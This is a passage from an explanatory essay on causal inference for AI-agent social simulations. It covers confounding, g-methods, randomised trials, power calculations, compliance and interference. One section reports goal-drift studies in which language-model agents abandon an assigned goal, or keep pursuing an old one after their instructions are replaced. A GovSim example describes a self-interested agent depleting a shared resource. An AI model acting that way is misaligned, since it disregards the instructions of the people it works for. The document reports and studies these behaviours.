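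Estimates of a message's effect can be biased when owners write in response to their agents' behavior. Suppose each interval's distance is 0.72 or 0.80 with equal probability, and messages have no effect. No owner writes in the first interval. In the second, owners write only if the first distance was 0.72, perhaps because the agent seemed stuck. The average distance then rises by 0.04 for agents with a message, from 0.72 to 0.76, and falls by 0.04 for the rest, from 0.80 to 0.76. The model with agent and day constants therefore gives an estimated message effect of 0.08.

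The error shrinks as the record gets longer, because a single unusual interval has less influence on the agent's average. If owners follow this rule throughout, the error is 0.08 divided by the number of intervals per agent. Agents in the AIvilization sample have about 37 intervals on average, so the error would be about 0.002, two thirds of the published effect of 0.0030. Real owners surely respond less mechanically, and if they write after large changes instead of small ones, the error has the opposite sign. But a long record alone does not make the error negligible compared with an effect this small.

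Adding past circumstances to the equation causes a problem when earlier messages influenced those circumstances. Suppose that in week one a coin toss decides which agents receive advice to study. The advice costs them wages, so 60% of the advised agents are short of money by week two, compared with 20% of the others. In week two, owners send advice to 80% of the agents that have enough money and to 20% of those that are short. The next table gives the chance of a good job at the end.

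| Money in week two | No advice | Advice in one week | Advice in both weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| Enough | 40% | 50% | 60% |

A raw comparison of agents advised twice with agents never advised gives 52% against 25%, a gap of 27 points. This overstates the effect because owners repeated the advice mainly to agents that could afford it. Comparing agents with the same amount of money in week two gives a gap of 20 points, which is also too high because it leaves out the harm the week-one advice did by making agents poorer.

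James Robins, an epidemiologist, developed a family of techniques called g-methods for this problem. One of them, the g-formula, uses the money that agents would have had under each policy:

P(job under a policy) = Σₘ P(*m* | week-one advice) × P(job | week-one advice, *m*, week-two advice),

where *m* is the amount of money in week two. With advice in both weeks, the chance of a good job is 0.6 × 30% + 0.4 × 60% = 42%. With no advice, it is 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 40% = 34%. The true effect of advising every agent in both weeks instead of none is therefore 8 points.

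Another g-method gets the same answer by weighting the agents. Of every 100 agents advised in week one, 60 are short of money, and 12 of those receive advice again. Each of these 12 counts five times, to stand for all 60. Of the 40 with enough money, 32 receive advice again, and each counts 1.25 times. The weighted group then has the same mix of poor and comfortable agents as if all 100 had received advice again.

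G-methods would suit AIvilization better than a single regression because the platform records savings, jobs and housing over time. But they assume that owners' decisions are random given the agent's recorded history, and unlike matching, they need this to hold every week. Both methods give the wrong answer if owners who repeat the advice are also more attentive.

### Using future messages as a check

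A message sent next week cannot have changed an agent this week. An analyst can exploit this by adding the next interval's messages to the model as a false exposure:

*d*ₐₜ = αₐ + λ(day) + β*z*ₐₜ + θ*z*ₐ,ₜ₊₁ + γ*x*ₐₜ + εₐₜ.

The current messages have to stay in the equation because owners often write on several days in a row. Without the current messages, next week's messages could predict this week's portrait just because they are correlated with this week's messages.

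If θ is clearly different from zero, something other than the effect of messages links them to changes in the portrait. Owners may be reacting to the change, or a longer event, such as a spell of unemployment, may be causing both. An estimate of θ close to β would be especially damaging, because messages would then predict changes that happened before they were sent about as well as changes that happened at the time.

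A θ near zero would be somewhat reassuring if its confidence interval were narrow. A confidence interval from −0.003 to 0.003 would allow a false effect as large as the published one. The check also misses events that begin and end within one time interval, such as a quarrel that the agent records in its diary on the day its owner writes about it. Fan and colleagues' published model uses only messages from the same time interval, but the message times it relies on would be enough to run this check.

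### Outages and rule changes

In a natural experiment, an accident changes exposure for reasons unrelated to how the agents are doing. Suppose a fault in one version of an AIvilization app stopped owners from sending messages for a week while their agents kept running. Comparing all the agents of affected owners with all the agents of unaffected owners would come close to a randomised trial, as long as the two groups of owners were otherwise similar and the fault affected the agents only by blocking messages.

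*The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) tried to use an outage at Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents that opened in late January 2026, to separate what the agents did by themselves from what people told them to do. Many agents on the site wake on a fixed schedule, whereas a person can prompt an agent at any time, so Li measured how regularly each agent posted by dividing the standard deviation of the gaps between its posts by their mean. Li took a value below 0.5 as a sign of an autonomous agent and a value above 1 as a sign of human influence. Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% were classed as autonomous and 54.8% as human-influenced.

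A security breach took the site offline on 31 January, and when it returned on 3 February every agent needed new login credentials. Li argues that the order in which agents returned confirms the classification, but he gives two conflicting accounts of it. He writes in one passage that human-influenced agents returned first, making up 87.7% of those that posted in the first six hours. In another, he says autonomous agents returned first because they needed no manual help, and that their share rose from 9.2% before the outage to 47.9% in the days after it.

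Li's calculation, as he describes it, may explain both results. He calls the outage 44 hours long, but the times he gives are about 68 hours apart. An agent that posted every four hours before and after the outage might have sixty gaps of 4 hours and one of 68. The standard deviation of those gaps is about 1.6 times their mean, so this agent would count as human-influenced despite its regular schedule. The long gap alone would often put agents in that category if they had posted before the outage and returned soon after it. The 47.9% comes from a separate analysis of three-day windows, which would leave out the long gap. Li mentions no correction for the outage, and he had no agents known to be autonomous or human-directed on which to test the method.

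Li also compared what agents wrote before and after the outage. Posts hostile to humans fell from 0.43% to 0.06% of the total, which he takes as evidence that people had been prompting such posts. But the outage affected the whole site, so there is no unaffected group from which to estimate how much the topic would have faded anyway. The population was also changing. Of 629 agents he had initially classed as autonomous, 474 never posted again, while 37,130 new agents arrived after the initial period.

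*Form Without Function* (2026) examines changes to Moltbook's instruction files, which agents download and follow as a checklist. It identifies six changes from archived copies and, for most of them, compares the site in the seven days before and after. These are closer to changes in an agent's instructions than an outage is, but several of the comparisons overlap. Moltbook introduced a limit on comments on 31 January, the day the site went down. It cut the interval between scheduled visits from four hours to 30 minutes on 5 February, and added limits for new agents in their first 24 hours on 8 February. The comparison for the 5 February change therefore has the outage in the week before and the new-agent limits in the week after.

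The limits on new agents offer the best chance of a fair comparison, because they did not apply to older agents. The study reports that activity fell by 88%. Suppose this means that new agents went from 50 actions a day to 6, while older agents went from 50 to 40 as interest in the site declined. Subtracting the older agents' fall of 10 from the new agents' fall of 44 leaves a fall of 34 actions a day that the limits could explain. This calculation, called difference-in-differences, assumes that both groups would have declined by the same amount without the limits. It cannot isolate the effect of a change that every agent received at once, because there is no unaffected group to compare against.

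### Learning causes from simulation records

The methods described so far start with a suspected cause, such as advice to study. *CAMO* (Yu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that starts with a chosen outcome, searches a simulation's records for its causes, and then tests some of them by intervention. The system is designed for outcomes of a whole simulated society, such as polarisation or cooperation, rather than the career of one agent.

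CAMO uses five language-model agents that work outside the simulation. They first turn background texts about the subject into competing causal hypotheses, then define quantities computable from the logs, such as ratios, moving averages or measures of a social network. The system keeps a new quantity if it reduces uncertainty about the outcome by more than a set threshold, and drops it if the others make it redundant. It aims for a small set, called a Markov boundary, that contains all the information the available quantities hold about the outcome.

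Standard causal discovery algorithms then infer arrows between these quantities by testing which remain correlated when others are held constant. These tests often can't determine an arrow's direction. If advice leads to study and study leads to a good job, advice and the job will be unrelated among agents that study equally. The same is true if studying prompts owners to give advice and also leads to a good job. The logs fit both diagrams, but giving advice would help agents get good jobs only in the first.

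CAMO settles some of these cases by running the simulation in pairs, changing the suspected cause between the two runs while holding other sources of randomness fixed. It repeats this under several configurations and accepts a causal arrow if the outcome changes consistently. If the results contradict the current hypothesis, CAMO revises it and starts another round.

The mathematical guarantee for the search of the logs concerns *F*, the information about the outcome that the logs contain but the selected quantities miss. Yu and colleagues assume that each round has at least a probability *p* of finding a useful quantity, and that each such find cuts *F* by at least a fraction *C*. They show that after *t* rounds the expected value of *F* is at most (1 − *pC*)ᵗ times its starting value. If *p* is 0.5 and *C* is 0.4, for example, at most 11% remains on average after ten rounds. But even if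 *F* reached zero, the selected quantities would capture only the information in the logs. An owner's unrecorded attention could still be a common cause of the advice and the job. Some of the discovery algorithms CAMO can use allow for hidden common causes, but they leave more arrows undecided.

Yu and colleagues tested CAMO on a simulated delivery platform that they built using statistics from the Chinese delivery company Meituan. They knew the platform's causal structure but hid it from CAMO, so they could check the causal arrows it found against the true ones. A public platform like AIvilization has no known structure to check against. The simulation is also a favourable setting because it runs entirely on the researchers' computers, so they can repeat it with one thing changed. A similar probe in AIvilization could replace an agent's stored goal, but it could not recreate the messages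 that the agent's owner would have sent on seeing it live differently.

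## Giving the instruction at random to individual agents

AIvilization can randomly choose which new agents start with the advice to study, though it cannot recreate the messages an owner would have sent if events had gone differently. The choice does not depend on how attentive an owner is, and owners can behave as they like afterwards.

### A trial of the study advice

The trial would use the two messages proposed earlier: the instruction not to take a job until the education score reaches 110, and a neutral message of similar length. An agent now counts as a success if it holds a job in the top three of the platform's six tiers (chef and above) just after the twelfth weekly hiring round, a definition that keeps the arithmetic simple. By Fan and colleagues' counts, 2,581 of 11,856 employed characters (22%) had such a job.

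The trial enrolls every new agent whose owner agrees to take part. As soon as an agent is created, and before its owner has written anything to it, a program randomly assigns it the instruction, the neutral message or no message. No agent has savings, a job or a track record at that point, so neither a head start nor an owner's reaction to earlier success can explain a later gap between the groups. Follow-up also starts at the same point for all three groups, which rules out immortal time bias.

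The platform writes the message into the memory field for long-term goals. In the ordinary logs, a study goal may arrive on a day when the owner also gives commands and chats with the agent. In the experiment, its arrival doesn't depend on whether the owner is paying attention. Owners can still help their agents afterwards, and if seeing a study goal makes them help more, that extra help is part of the instruction's effect.

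An unlucky draw could still give one group more of the keen players. To limit this, the program first sorts agents into blocks by what is recorded at creation, such as registration day, personality type and whether the owner has played before. The owner's history is probably the most useful of these, since new agents start out much alike. The program then randomly assigns a third of each block to each condition. *Improving Behavioral Alignment in LLM Social Simulations via Context Formation and Navigation* (2026) uses a similar scheme in a simulated experiment on waiting lines, randomly assigning each subject's place in the sequence and whether it is informed or uninformed within each cohort.

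After the draw, the experimenters compare the groups on everything recorded beforehand. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) reports such balance checks for a field experiment at Alibaba that randomised customer service workers to test an AI agent they supervised. A large imbalance usually means the assignment program has a bug, such as a default setting that sends every agent from one app version to the same group.

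The neutral message is needed because any new goal may change what an agent does, for instance by making its planner rebuild its plans. Comparing the instruction with the neutral message isolates the effect of the advice to study. Comparing the neutral message with no message shows whether receiving a goal has an effect in itself. Neutral text is hard to write because even a message with no advice about studying may help an agent. An agent that follows "Get to know your neighbours", for example, may gain useful trading partners.

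The experimenters also fix the outcome, the date and the statistical test in advance. Different tests can lead to different conclusions, so someone who chose a test after seeing the data could report whichever result they preferred. In the high-technology production task of the AIvilization planner experiment, agents with the full planner ended with about 34,800 coins more net worth on average than agents limited to a single branch of planning (95% interval 18,001 to 52,668). But a rank-based test, which gives very rich agents no extra weight, found no significant difference (*p* = 0.36). Fan and colleagues report both results.

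Finally, every agent stays in the group it was randomly assigned to. Agents whose owners quit count as failures, since the instruction may have made the owners quit.

A small pilot can catch faults in the message before the trial begins. For example, chef is the lowest job that counts as a success, and under the platform's default settings it requires an education score of at least 113. An agent that stopped at the message's figure of 110 would fall just short, so it would be better to raise the figure.

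### How many agents the trial needs

Let *p*₀ be the success rate with the neutral message and *p*₁ the rate with the instruction. The number of agents needed in each group is about

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₀(1 − *p*₀) + *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₀)².

The 1.96 is how many standard errors the estimate must lie from zero to be significant at the 5% level. The 0.84 is the extra margin that gives the trial an 80% chance of getting there, which statisticians call 80% power. If 25% of agents succeed without the advice and the experimenters want to be able to detect a gain of 5 points, then

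*n* = 7.84 × (0.1875 + 0.21) / 0.05² ≈ 1,250.

Three groups therefore take 3,750 agents. Detecting half the gain, 2.5 points, takes almost four times as many, about 4,850 per group.

With only 500 agents per group, the smallest gain the trial could reliably detect is about 8 points. If the true gain were 5 points, the trial would produce a significant result only about 43% of the time. A positive estimate would have to exceed 5.5 points to be significant, so every significant positive result would exaggerate the gain.

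Blocks slightly reduce the number of agents the trial needs. In the earlier example, 40% of agents with engaged owners succeeded, compared with 10% of agents with casual owners. If the blocks separated those two kinds of owner perfectly, the trial would need about 12% fewer agents, because the difference between the kinds of owner would no longer add noise to the comparison.

These figures are numbers of agents, not log entries. The Alibaba experiment generated 680,676 service chats, but it randomly assigned the 647 workers who handled them. Two chats handled by the same person share that person's habits, so they provide less information than two chats handled by different people. Likewise, a thousand purchases by one agent provide less information than a thousand purchases by different agents.

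### Varying several causes at once

Simulations made it easy to vary causes deliberately, and researchers soon automated the process. Manning, Zhu and Horton (2024), in *Automated Social Science*, built a system that took a one-line scenario, such as two people bargaining over a mug. The language model GPT-4 proposed an outcome and some possible causes. The system then ran the conversations and fitted an equation whose form it had chosen in advance.

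For the mug, the outcome was whether the buyer and seller agreed on a deal. The buyer's budget took nine values, the seller's minimum price nine, and the seller's emotional attachment to the mug five. The system ran one conversation for each of the 9 × 9 × 5 = 405 combinations. Each budget therefore occurred equally often with each minimum price and each level of attachment, so none of these causes could confound another. An extra dollar in the buyer's budget raised the chance of a deal by 3.7 percentage points on average, and an extra dollar on the seller's minimum price lowered it by 3.5.

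Such experiments are useful even though a language model could predict their results. When Manning and colleagues had GPT-4 predict the 12 effects in their four scenarios, it got the direction right for 10, but its predictions were on average 13.2 times as large as the measured effects. A current model might do better. But the direction of the study advice's effect is in doubt, and an owner would also need the right size to judge whether the advice is worth the lost wages.

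Crossing several causes would suit AIvilization because good jobs require housing as well as education. One random draw could decide whether an agent gets the study advice, and a separate draw could decide whether it gets advice to improve its housing. A neutral message would replace any advice the agent does not get. Every agent then contributes to both comparisons, so about 2,500 agents could test the average effect of each piece of advice. Testing whether the study advice works better in combination with the housing advice would take many more, because the estimate of that difference has twice the standard error of the estimate of an average effect. Detecting a difference of 5 points would take roughly 10,000 agents.

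*Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* (2026) applies the same reasoning to collective patterns of behaviour. Several rules could produce the same pattern, so the paper measures the effect of intervening on a suspected rule. It then checks whether the effect holds for other models and wordings.

### Running the same task three times

When no human owner is involved, researchers can give the same task to the same kind of agent under every condition. Shao, Fang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Beyond End-to-End Success*, using agents on long computer-security exercises. To finish, an agent had to find a piece of information, carry out a series of steps and then use the information again. Many runs failed, and the researchers suspected that the agents were getting stuck before they found the information.

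Shao and colleagues generated 92 versions of the task from 92 random seeds, the numbers that fix a program's random choices. They ran each version three times, once with a hint about the suspected obstacle, once with a neutral message and once with no message, for a total of 276 runs. The hint and the neutral message had the same number of bytes and lines, and each arrived just after the agent's second completed command, regardless of how well the run was going. The researchers fixed the messages, the order of the runs and the main outcome in advance. They chose whether the agent found the information as the main outcome because the hint was meant to help with that step.

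For the model Gemini 2.5 Flash, 87 pairs of runs were usable.

| | Found it with the neutral message | Did not find it with the neutral message |
|---|---|---|
| Found it with the hint | 54 | 29 |
| Did not find it with the hint | 3 | 1 |

The success rate was 95.4% with the hint (83 of 87) and 65.5% with the neutral message (57 of 87), a difference of 29.9 points. To test it, Shao and colleagues used the exact McNemar test, which looks only at the 32 pairs with different results. If the hint did nothing, each of these pairs would be equally likely to favour either message, like a coin toss. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 29 to 3 is then

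*p* = 2 × (1 + 32 + 496 + 4,960) / 2³² ≈ 0.0000026.

The terms in brackets are the numbers of ways that none, one, two or three of the 32 pairs can favour the neutral message. The factor of 2 in front accounts for equally uneven splits in the other direction.

Matching by seed guarantees that both messages are tested on equally hard tasks, but here it did little to improve precision. If the two runs in a pair had been unrelated, about 54 pairs would have succeeded under both messages (0.954 × 0.655 × 87), and 54 did. Which runs failed apparently depended mostly on the agent's own random choices, not on the version of the task.

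Shao and colleagues then repeated the experiment unchanged on a newer model, Gemini 3.7 Flash. Only one pair favoured the hint and 19 favoured the neutral message, a difference of −19.8 points. A trial on AIvilization would also measure the effect of advice only on the model running the agents at the time. If the platform changed models halfway through, the groups would remain comparable, but the result would average two effects that might have opposite signs.

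Five runs with the neutral message and two with no message crashed for technical reasons, while none with the hint did. The original plan had no rule for crashed runs, so Shao and colleagues wrote down, before looking at any outcomes, that they would exclude them. The result stayed highly significant whether they later counted all five crashed neutral runs as successes or as failures. On AIvilization, the same approach would suit agents lost to a server fault but not agents whose owners lost interest, since the instruction may have caused that.

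An earlier attempt by the same group targeted a later stage of the task. Only two of five pairs reached that stage under both messages, and every run in those pairs succeeded, so the attempt showed almost nothing. Giving the advice on the first day avoids this problem because every agent is still there to receive it.

### Agents that ignore the advice

Comparing the groups as randomly assigned, whether or not each agent followed the instruction, gives the effect of telling agents to study first. Statisticians call this the effect of assignment or the intention-to-treat effect. An owner deciding whether to give the advice needs to know this effect, since the owner cannot guarantee that the agent will follow it. But it usually understates how much studying first helps the agents that do it.

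Comparing only the agents that obeyed with the neutral group can give a misleading estimate of that second effect. Suppose the instruction has no effect on success and 25% of the agents with the neutral message succeed. In the instructed group, 60% of agents follow the advice, and 35% of those succeed. Of the other 40%, 10% succeed. The instructed group's overall success rate is then 0.6 × 35% + 0.4 × 10% = 25%, the same as the neutral group's. But the success rate of the agents that obeyed is 10 percentage points higher than the neutral group's, perhaps because an agent can study for weeks only if it has found a way to feed itself. The men who reliably took their placebo in the Coronary Drug Project had a similar advantage.

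Comparing the obedient agents with neutral-group agents that also studied does not fix this problem, because only the instruction was assigned at random, and agents still chose whether to study. The neutral-group agents studied without being told to, so they may be more determined or better funded than agents that studied only because they were told to.

The bargaining experiment by Manning and colleagues shows how this mistake can spoil good data. The buyer's budget and the seller's minimum price both affected how long the conversation lasted. The researchers then controlled for whether the two had reached a deal, as an analyst might who saw it as another factor to hold constant. Both effects shrank towards zero and were no longer statistically significant. A deal, like obedience, happens after the experimenters have set the causes and partly because of them, so holding it constant undoes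 the benefit of the experimental design.

### Whether the instruction lasts

When a trial finds no effect, the advice may be useless, or it may never have reached the agent's decisions. To tell these apart, the experimenters can check that the message is in the memory field and in the text that the planner sends to the language model, and compare the groups' weekly hours of study and job applications. An owner may also have replaced the goal during the trial. Agents whose goal has disappeared stay in the analysis, but counting them helps to explain a small effect.

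An instruction can lose influence over an agent's behaviour even while it stays in memory. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, call this goal drift, and they measured it in four language models that played a portfolio manager in a simulated stock market. Each agent had a goal, such as maximising profits, but received news items and emails from stakeholders that pushed it towards a conflicting goal, such as cutting emissions. The drift score measured how much less of its budget the agent invested in line with its original goal than in a run without this pressure. A drop from 80% to 60% of the budget would give a score of 0.2.

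When the prompt only stated the profit goal, the scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93. Adding sentences that told the agent to pursue this goal alone reduced them significantly. Agents advised to study on AIvilization also face competing pressures. For example, a hungry agent has an obvious reason to take a job. These pressures come from the rules of the world rather than from messages written to change the agent's mind, so the drift may be much larger or smaller.

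Another experiment is closer to "study until your score reaches 110". The agents had to pursue profits, notice when the firm's assets passed a threshold, and then switch to cutting emissions. Three of the four models drifted substantially, and they drifted more when the first phase was longer. The exception, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, showed almost no drift after 64 steps. Agents failed to sell their old holdings more often than they bought the wrong new ones.

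Arike and colleagues looked for the cause by altering the first phase. When they replaced it with meaningless filler of the same length, the agents drifted little. When they kept the phase but replaced the agent's own replies with random text, drift increased with the number of such replies. They take this to suggest that agents imitate their own record. An AIvilization agent with weeks of study in its memory might then keep studying after it reaches 110, so the experimenters should also check whether agents that pass the threshold start applying for jobs.

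Newer models do better on the simple test. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) used a strongly worded goal and found essentially no drift over 30 steps in any model except the older GPT-4o mini. But several of the models that had not drifted did so when they took over a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted. In a further test, the researchers replaced the goal in an agent's standing instructions after 15 steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing the old goal.

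Advice may therefore have less effect on an agent with a long history than on a new one, and a trial that gives the advice only when agents are created would not reveal this. The models tested date from 2024 and 2025, and results varied so much between them that a trial should measure adherence in the model the platform uses. It also takes little extra work to ask agents about their goals, and in the experiments by Arike and colleagues the stated goals matched the drift in behaviour fairly well. Experimenters should ask a copy of the agent, because the question could remind the original of a goal it had stopped following.

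### Consent, and suggestions to owners

Fan and colleagues thank the players of AIvilization for taking part in a "public experiment". Players who joined on those terms have not necessarily agreed to let researchers choose a goal for their agents, especially one that may cost an agent weeks of wages. The researchers should ask for consent before the random draw. If players already knew their agent's condition when asked, those who disliked the study goal would refuse, and only the instructed group would lose them.

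The request can explain that the agent may start with one of several goals, that some may slow its progress, and that the owner can change the goal at any time. The researchers can wait until afterwards to reveal the exact wording of the goals, so that owners in the neutral group don't adopt the study advice. The result will apply to owners willing to take part, who may be more engaged than other owners.

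If the platform cannot or should not set goals for owners, it can randomise a suggestion instead. Half the owners see a tip recommending the study instruction, the other half see a neutral tip, and all of them decide for themselves whether to send the instruction. Suppose 50% of owners shown the neutral tip send it, compared with 70% of those shown the study tip, and the success rates for all agents in each group are 27.5% and 28.5%.

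The success rates differ by only 1 point because the tip changed the behaviour of only 20% of owners. Half would have sent the instruction anyway and 30% would not send it in either case, so the tip makes no difference to their agents. The whole point must come from the remaining 20%:

effect among owners who respond = (28.5 − 27.5) / (70 − 50) = 1 / 20 = 5 percentage points,

where the 1/20 is a fraction of an agent's chance of success. Economists call this an instrumental-variable estimate, with the random tip as the instrument.

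Random assignment makes the two groups of owners comparable, but the division needs further assumptions, including that the tip affects success only by getting owners to send the instruction. If the tip also reminded owners to log in and feed their agents, and this alone raised the success rate by half a point, the true effect of the instruction would be 2.5 points, but the formula would still give 5. The neutral tip is meant to cancel out the effect of such reminders, but it won't cancel out the effect of owners responding to the study tip by talking to their agents about education without setting a goal.

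The formula also works only if no owner does the opposite of what the tip recommends. Suppose 25% of owners send the instruction only because of the tip, and another 5% would have sent it but don't because of the tip. The share of owners who send it still rises by 20 points. If the instruction raises the success rate by 5 points for the first group's agents and by 10 points for the second group's, the tip raises the overall success rate by 0.25 × 5 − 0.05 × 10 = 0.75 points. The formula then gives 0.75 / 0.20 = 3.75 points, which is lower than the effect for either group. As in the direct trial, one agent's instruction must also not affect another agent's chance of success.

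The estimate applies to owners who send the instruction because they received a tip. It leaves out the owners who would have sent it anyway, who produced the pattern in the original AIvilization logs. Their agents may benefit more from the instruction because these owners follow it up, or less because the agents would have done well without it.

The greatest drawback is the sample size. To detect a rise from 27.5% to 28.5%, the trial needs

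*n* = 7.84 × (0.1994 + 0.2038) / 0.01² ≈ 31,600

agents in each group, or about 63,200 in all. The AIvilization portrait logs cover 26,434 characters. Split into two equal groups, that many agents could detect a difference of about 1.5 points in success, which corresponds to an effect of nearly 8 points among owners who respond.

A more persuasive tip would help more than a longer recruitment period. If a button that sets the goal with one click raised use from 50% to 90%, the same 5-point effect would produce a 2-point difference in success, and the study would need only about 8,000 agents per group. But the more the platform does to persuade owners, the more likely the tip is to affect their behaviour in other ways too.

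### Advice given many times

Owners often advise their agents repeatedly, and a single random draw when an agent is created cannot show when a reminder is useful. To test this, the platform can repeat the draw. For example, at the start of each game day, a program would select the unemployed agents that have enough food and send each one either a reminder to study, with a probability of 30%, or a neutral message. Researchers who study health advice sent to phones call this a micro-randomised trial.

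Each draw is a small experiment on what happens next, such as how many hours the agent studies that day. Because the program picks the message at random, an agent's bad week can no longer explain why it received a reminder, as it could in the portrait analysis. The program may use different probabilities for agents in different situations, such as 60% for agents with savings and 20% for agents without. The analyst then has to weight the observations as in the g-methods, but the probabilities are known, so the analyst doesn't have to guess at the owner's reasons.

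The short-term effect of a reminder may depend on the reminders an agent has already received. A first reminder might add two hours of study and a tenth might add none, so the average over all reminders applies to the mix that the program happened to send. The experimenters can estimate the effects of early and late reminders separately, but each estimate will then use fewer observations.

Repeated draws are much less informative about the job an agent holds after twelve weeks. Suppose the program tossed a fair coin once a week to decide whether to send a reminder. Each agent would have a 1 in 4,096 chance of receiving one in all twelve weeks. Among 26,434 agents, about six would be reminded every week and about six would never be reminded, far too few to compare. To learn whether steady advice leads to better jobs, the experimenters would have to randomly assign each agent a whole schedule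 at creation, such as a reminder every week, a reminder only when the agent can afford paid lessons, or none at all. They would then compare agents on different schedules in the same way as agents with and without the single instruction.

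## When instructed agents change the prospects of the others

A randomised trial can correctly show that study advice helps the agents that receive it, and still give the wrong idea of what would happen if every agent received it. In AIvilization this could happen because the education an agent needs for a job depends on how much the other agents have studied. Fan and colleagues give this rule for the score a job requires:

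required score = max(floor, score that separates the top share π of active agents from the rest).

Each job has its own floor and its own π. For a chief executive, the floor is 604 points and π is 6.5%, so an agent needs at least 604 points and must also be in roughly the top 6.5% of the population.

Suppose a world has 1,000 active agents, and more than 65 of them have at least 604 points. Only 65 can then qualify. A program picks 500 agents at random and tells them to study. They take 50 of the 65 places, and the other 500 agents take 15. In the A/B test, 10% of the instructed agents qualify, compared with 3% of the rest. Yet 65 agents, or 6.5%, would qualify whether the platform told all 1,000 to study or none of them.

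The seven-point gap is a real advantage for the instructed agents in that world, but they gain it by pushing other agents below the threshold. Statisticians call it interference when one agent's exposure changes another agent's outcome. Random assignment does not remove it, because the uninstructed agents no longer show what would happen in a world without the advice.

The example concerns eligibility, which is only one step towards a job. An AI-driven "mayor" then chooses among the eligible applicants, so agents compete again. Pay can also change, because wages in the three highest tiers rise with the required education score. Advising everyone might therefore raise chief executives' pay without increasing their number.

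### When the floor matters

If fewer than 65 agents reach the 604-point floor, the quota excludes none of them. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 agents would reach the floor without advice, and 90 would if all 1,000 were advised. Advising everyone then raises the number that qualify from 20 to the quota of 65. Agents that qualify don't displace others until the quota is filled, after which extra study only changes which agents qualify.

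Whether the floor or the quota limits entry can differ from job to job. The platform's 176 chief executives had a median education score of 1,293, more than twice the floor, so the quota may well have been the limit for them. For chefs, the floor is 113 points and the quota admits the top 44.8%. The six lowest-paid jobs employed 74% of the working characters, and the median score in each of those jobs was between 20 and 87. Probably far fewer than 44.8% of agents had 113 points, which would make the floor the limit for chefs.

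This matters for the trial proposed earlier, which counts any job at the level of chef or above as a success. Advice to study could let more agents become chefs without raising the requirement for others. A trial that counted only chief executives would be much more likely to measure displacement.

### Prices and conversation

Agents also affect one another through the market. Each good has a pool of stock and a pool of coins, and the platform keeps the product of the two constant. The price is the coins divided by the stock. Suppose the pools hold 1,000 circuit boards and 1,000,000 coins, so a board costs 1,000 coins. If the study advice leads 100 agents to buy a board each, 900 boards and about 1,111,000 coins remain, and the price rises to about 1,235. An uninstructed agent now pays almost a quarter more for a board, while an agent that makes boards can sell them for more. Both groups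 in an A/B test face the new price, so we can't measure the effect of the price rise by comparing them.

Conversation can instead make the measured gain too small, because instructed agents can pass the advice on. Suppose the advice would raise the success rate from 20% to 30% if everyone received it. In a mixed world, the instructed agents might still reach 30%, while the uninstructed agents pick up enough of the advice to reach 26%. An A/B test would then show a gain of 4 percentage points, although advising everyone would raise the success rate by 10.

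Advice that helps a group can even appear harmful. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, a simulation in which five agents share a resource, such as fish in a lake. Each month the agents decide how much to catch, and the remaining stock then doubles, up to the lake's limit of 100 tons. A full lake can therefore supply 50 tons a month indefinitely, but the stock collapses if it falls below 5 tons.

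Suppose that under these rules an unadvised agent tries to catch 20 tons a month, while an advised agent takes only a fifth of what the lake can replace. With no advised agents, the lake is empty after one month and each agent has 20 tons. With five advised agents, each catches 10 tons a month and has 120 tons after a year. If only two receive the advice, the group catches 80 tons in the first month and the stock recovers to 40. In the second month, the advised agents take 4 tons each and the others share the remaining 32. The advised agents finish with 14 tons each and the others with about 31. An A/B test within the group would suggest that the advice reduces an agent's catch by about 17 tons, although giving it to all five would increase each agent's catch by 100 tons.

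Piatti and colleagues also tested what one self-interested agent does to a group. They let four agents fish together for three months, then added a newcomer whose goal was to maximise its own profit. With GPT-4o, the group's catch fell from 55% to 31% of the most it could have taken sustainably. The newcomer had also missed the earlier discussions, so its goal may not explain the whole fall.

### Direct, spillover and total effects

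Interference is familiar from vaccine research, because a vaccinated person is less likely to infect others. Hudgens and Halloran (2008) defined separate effects for this situation, which *Causal Estimands for Analyses of Averted and Avertible Outcomes* restates for large groups. Let *Y*(1, *s*) be the average outcome of instructed agents in a world where a share *s* of agents receives the instruction, and *Y*(0, *s*) the average outcome of the uninstructed agents there. *Y*(0, 0) is the average in a world where nobody receives it. Then

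direct effect = *Y*(1, *s*) − *Y*(0, *s*)

spillover effect = *Y*(0, *s*) − *Y*(0, 0)

total effect = *Y*(1, *s*) − *Y*(0, 0) = direct effect + spillover effect.

Despite its name, the total effect describes only the instructed agents. The overall effect compares the average over all agents in the two worlds:

overall effect = *s* · *Y*(1, *s*) + (1 − *s*) · *Y*(0, *s*) − *Y*(0, 0).

If an instructed agent in the chief-executive example is 10/3 times as likely to qualify as an uninstructed one, whatever the share of instructed agents, the effects in percentage points are as follows.

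| Share instructed | Instructed agents that qualify | Uninstructed agents that qualify | Direct | Spillover | Total | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 17.6% | 5.3% | +12.3 | −1.2 | +11.1 | 0 |
| 50% | 10.0% | 3.0% | +7.0 | −3.5 | +3.5 | 0 |
| 90% | 7.0% | 2.1% | +4.9 | −4.4 | +0.5 | 0 |

An owner deciding whether to instruct one agent needs the direct effect at the current share of instructed agents, because one more hardly changes the world. The spillover effect measures how much other owners' advice harms or helps the agent of an owner who gives none. The total effect compares an instructed agent's prospects with those it would have had if no owner had given the advice. The platform needs the overall effect to decide whether to recommend the advice to everyone.

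These definitions assume that only the share of instructed agents matters, not which agents are instructed. If advice spreads through conversation, an agent with three instructed friends may fare differently from an agent with none. For such cases, Aronow and Samii use an "exposure mapping" in *Estimating Average Causal Effects Under General Interference* (2013). This rule uses the full list of who received the instruction to assign each agent to one of a few conditions, such as "instructed, with at least one instructed friend". The analyst then compares average outcomes between conditions, adjusting for how likely each agent was to be in each one.

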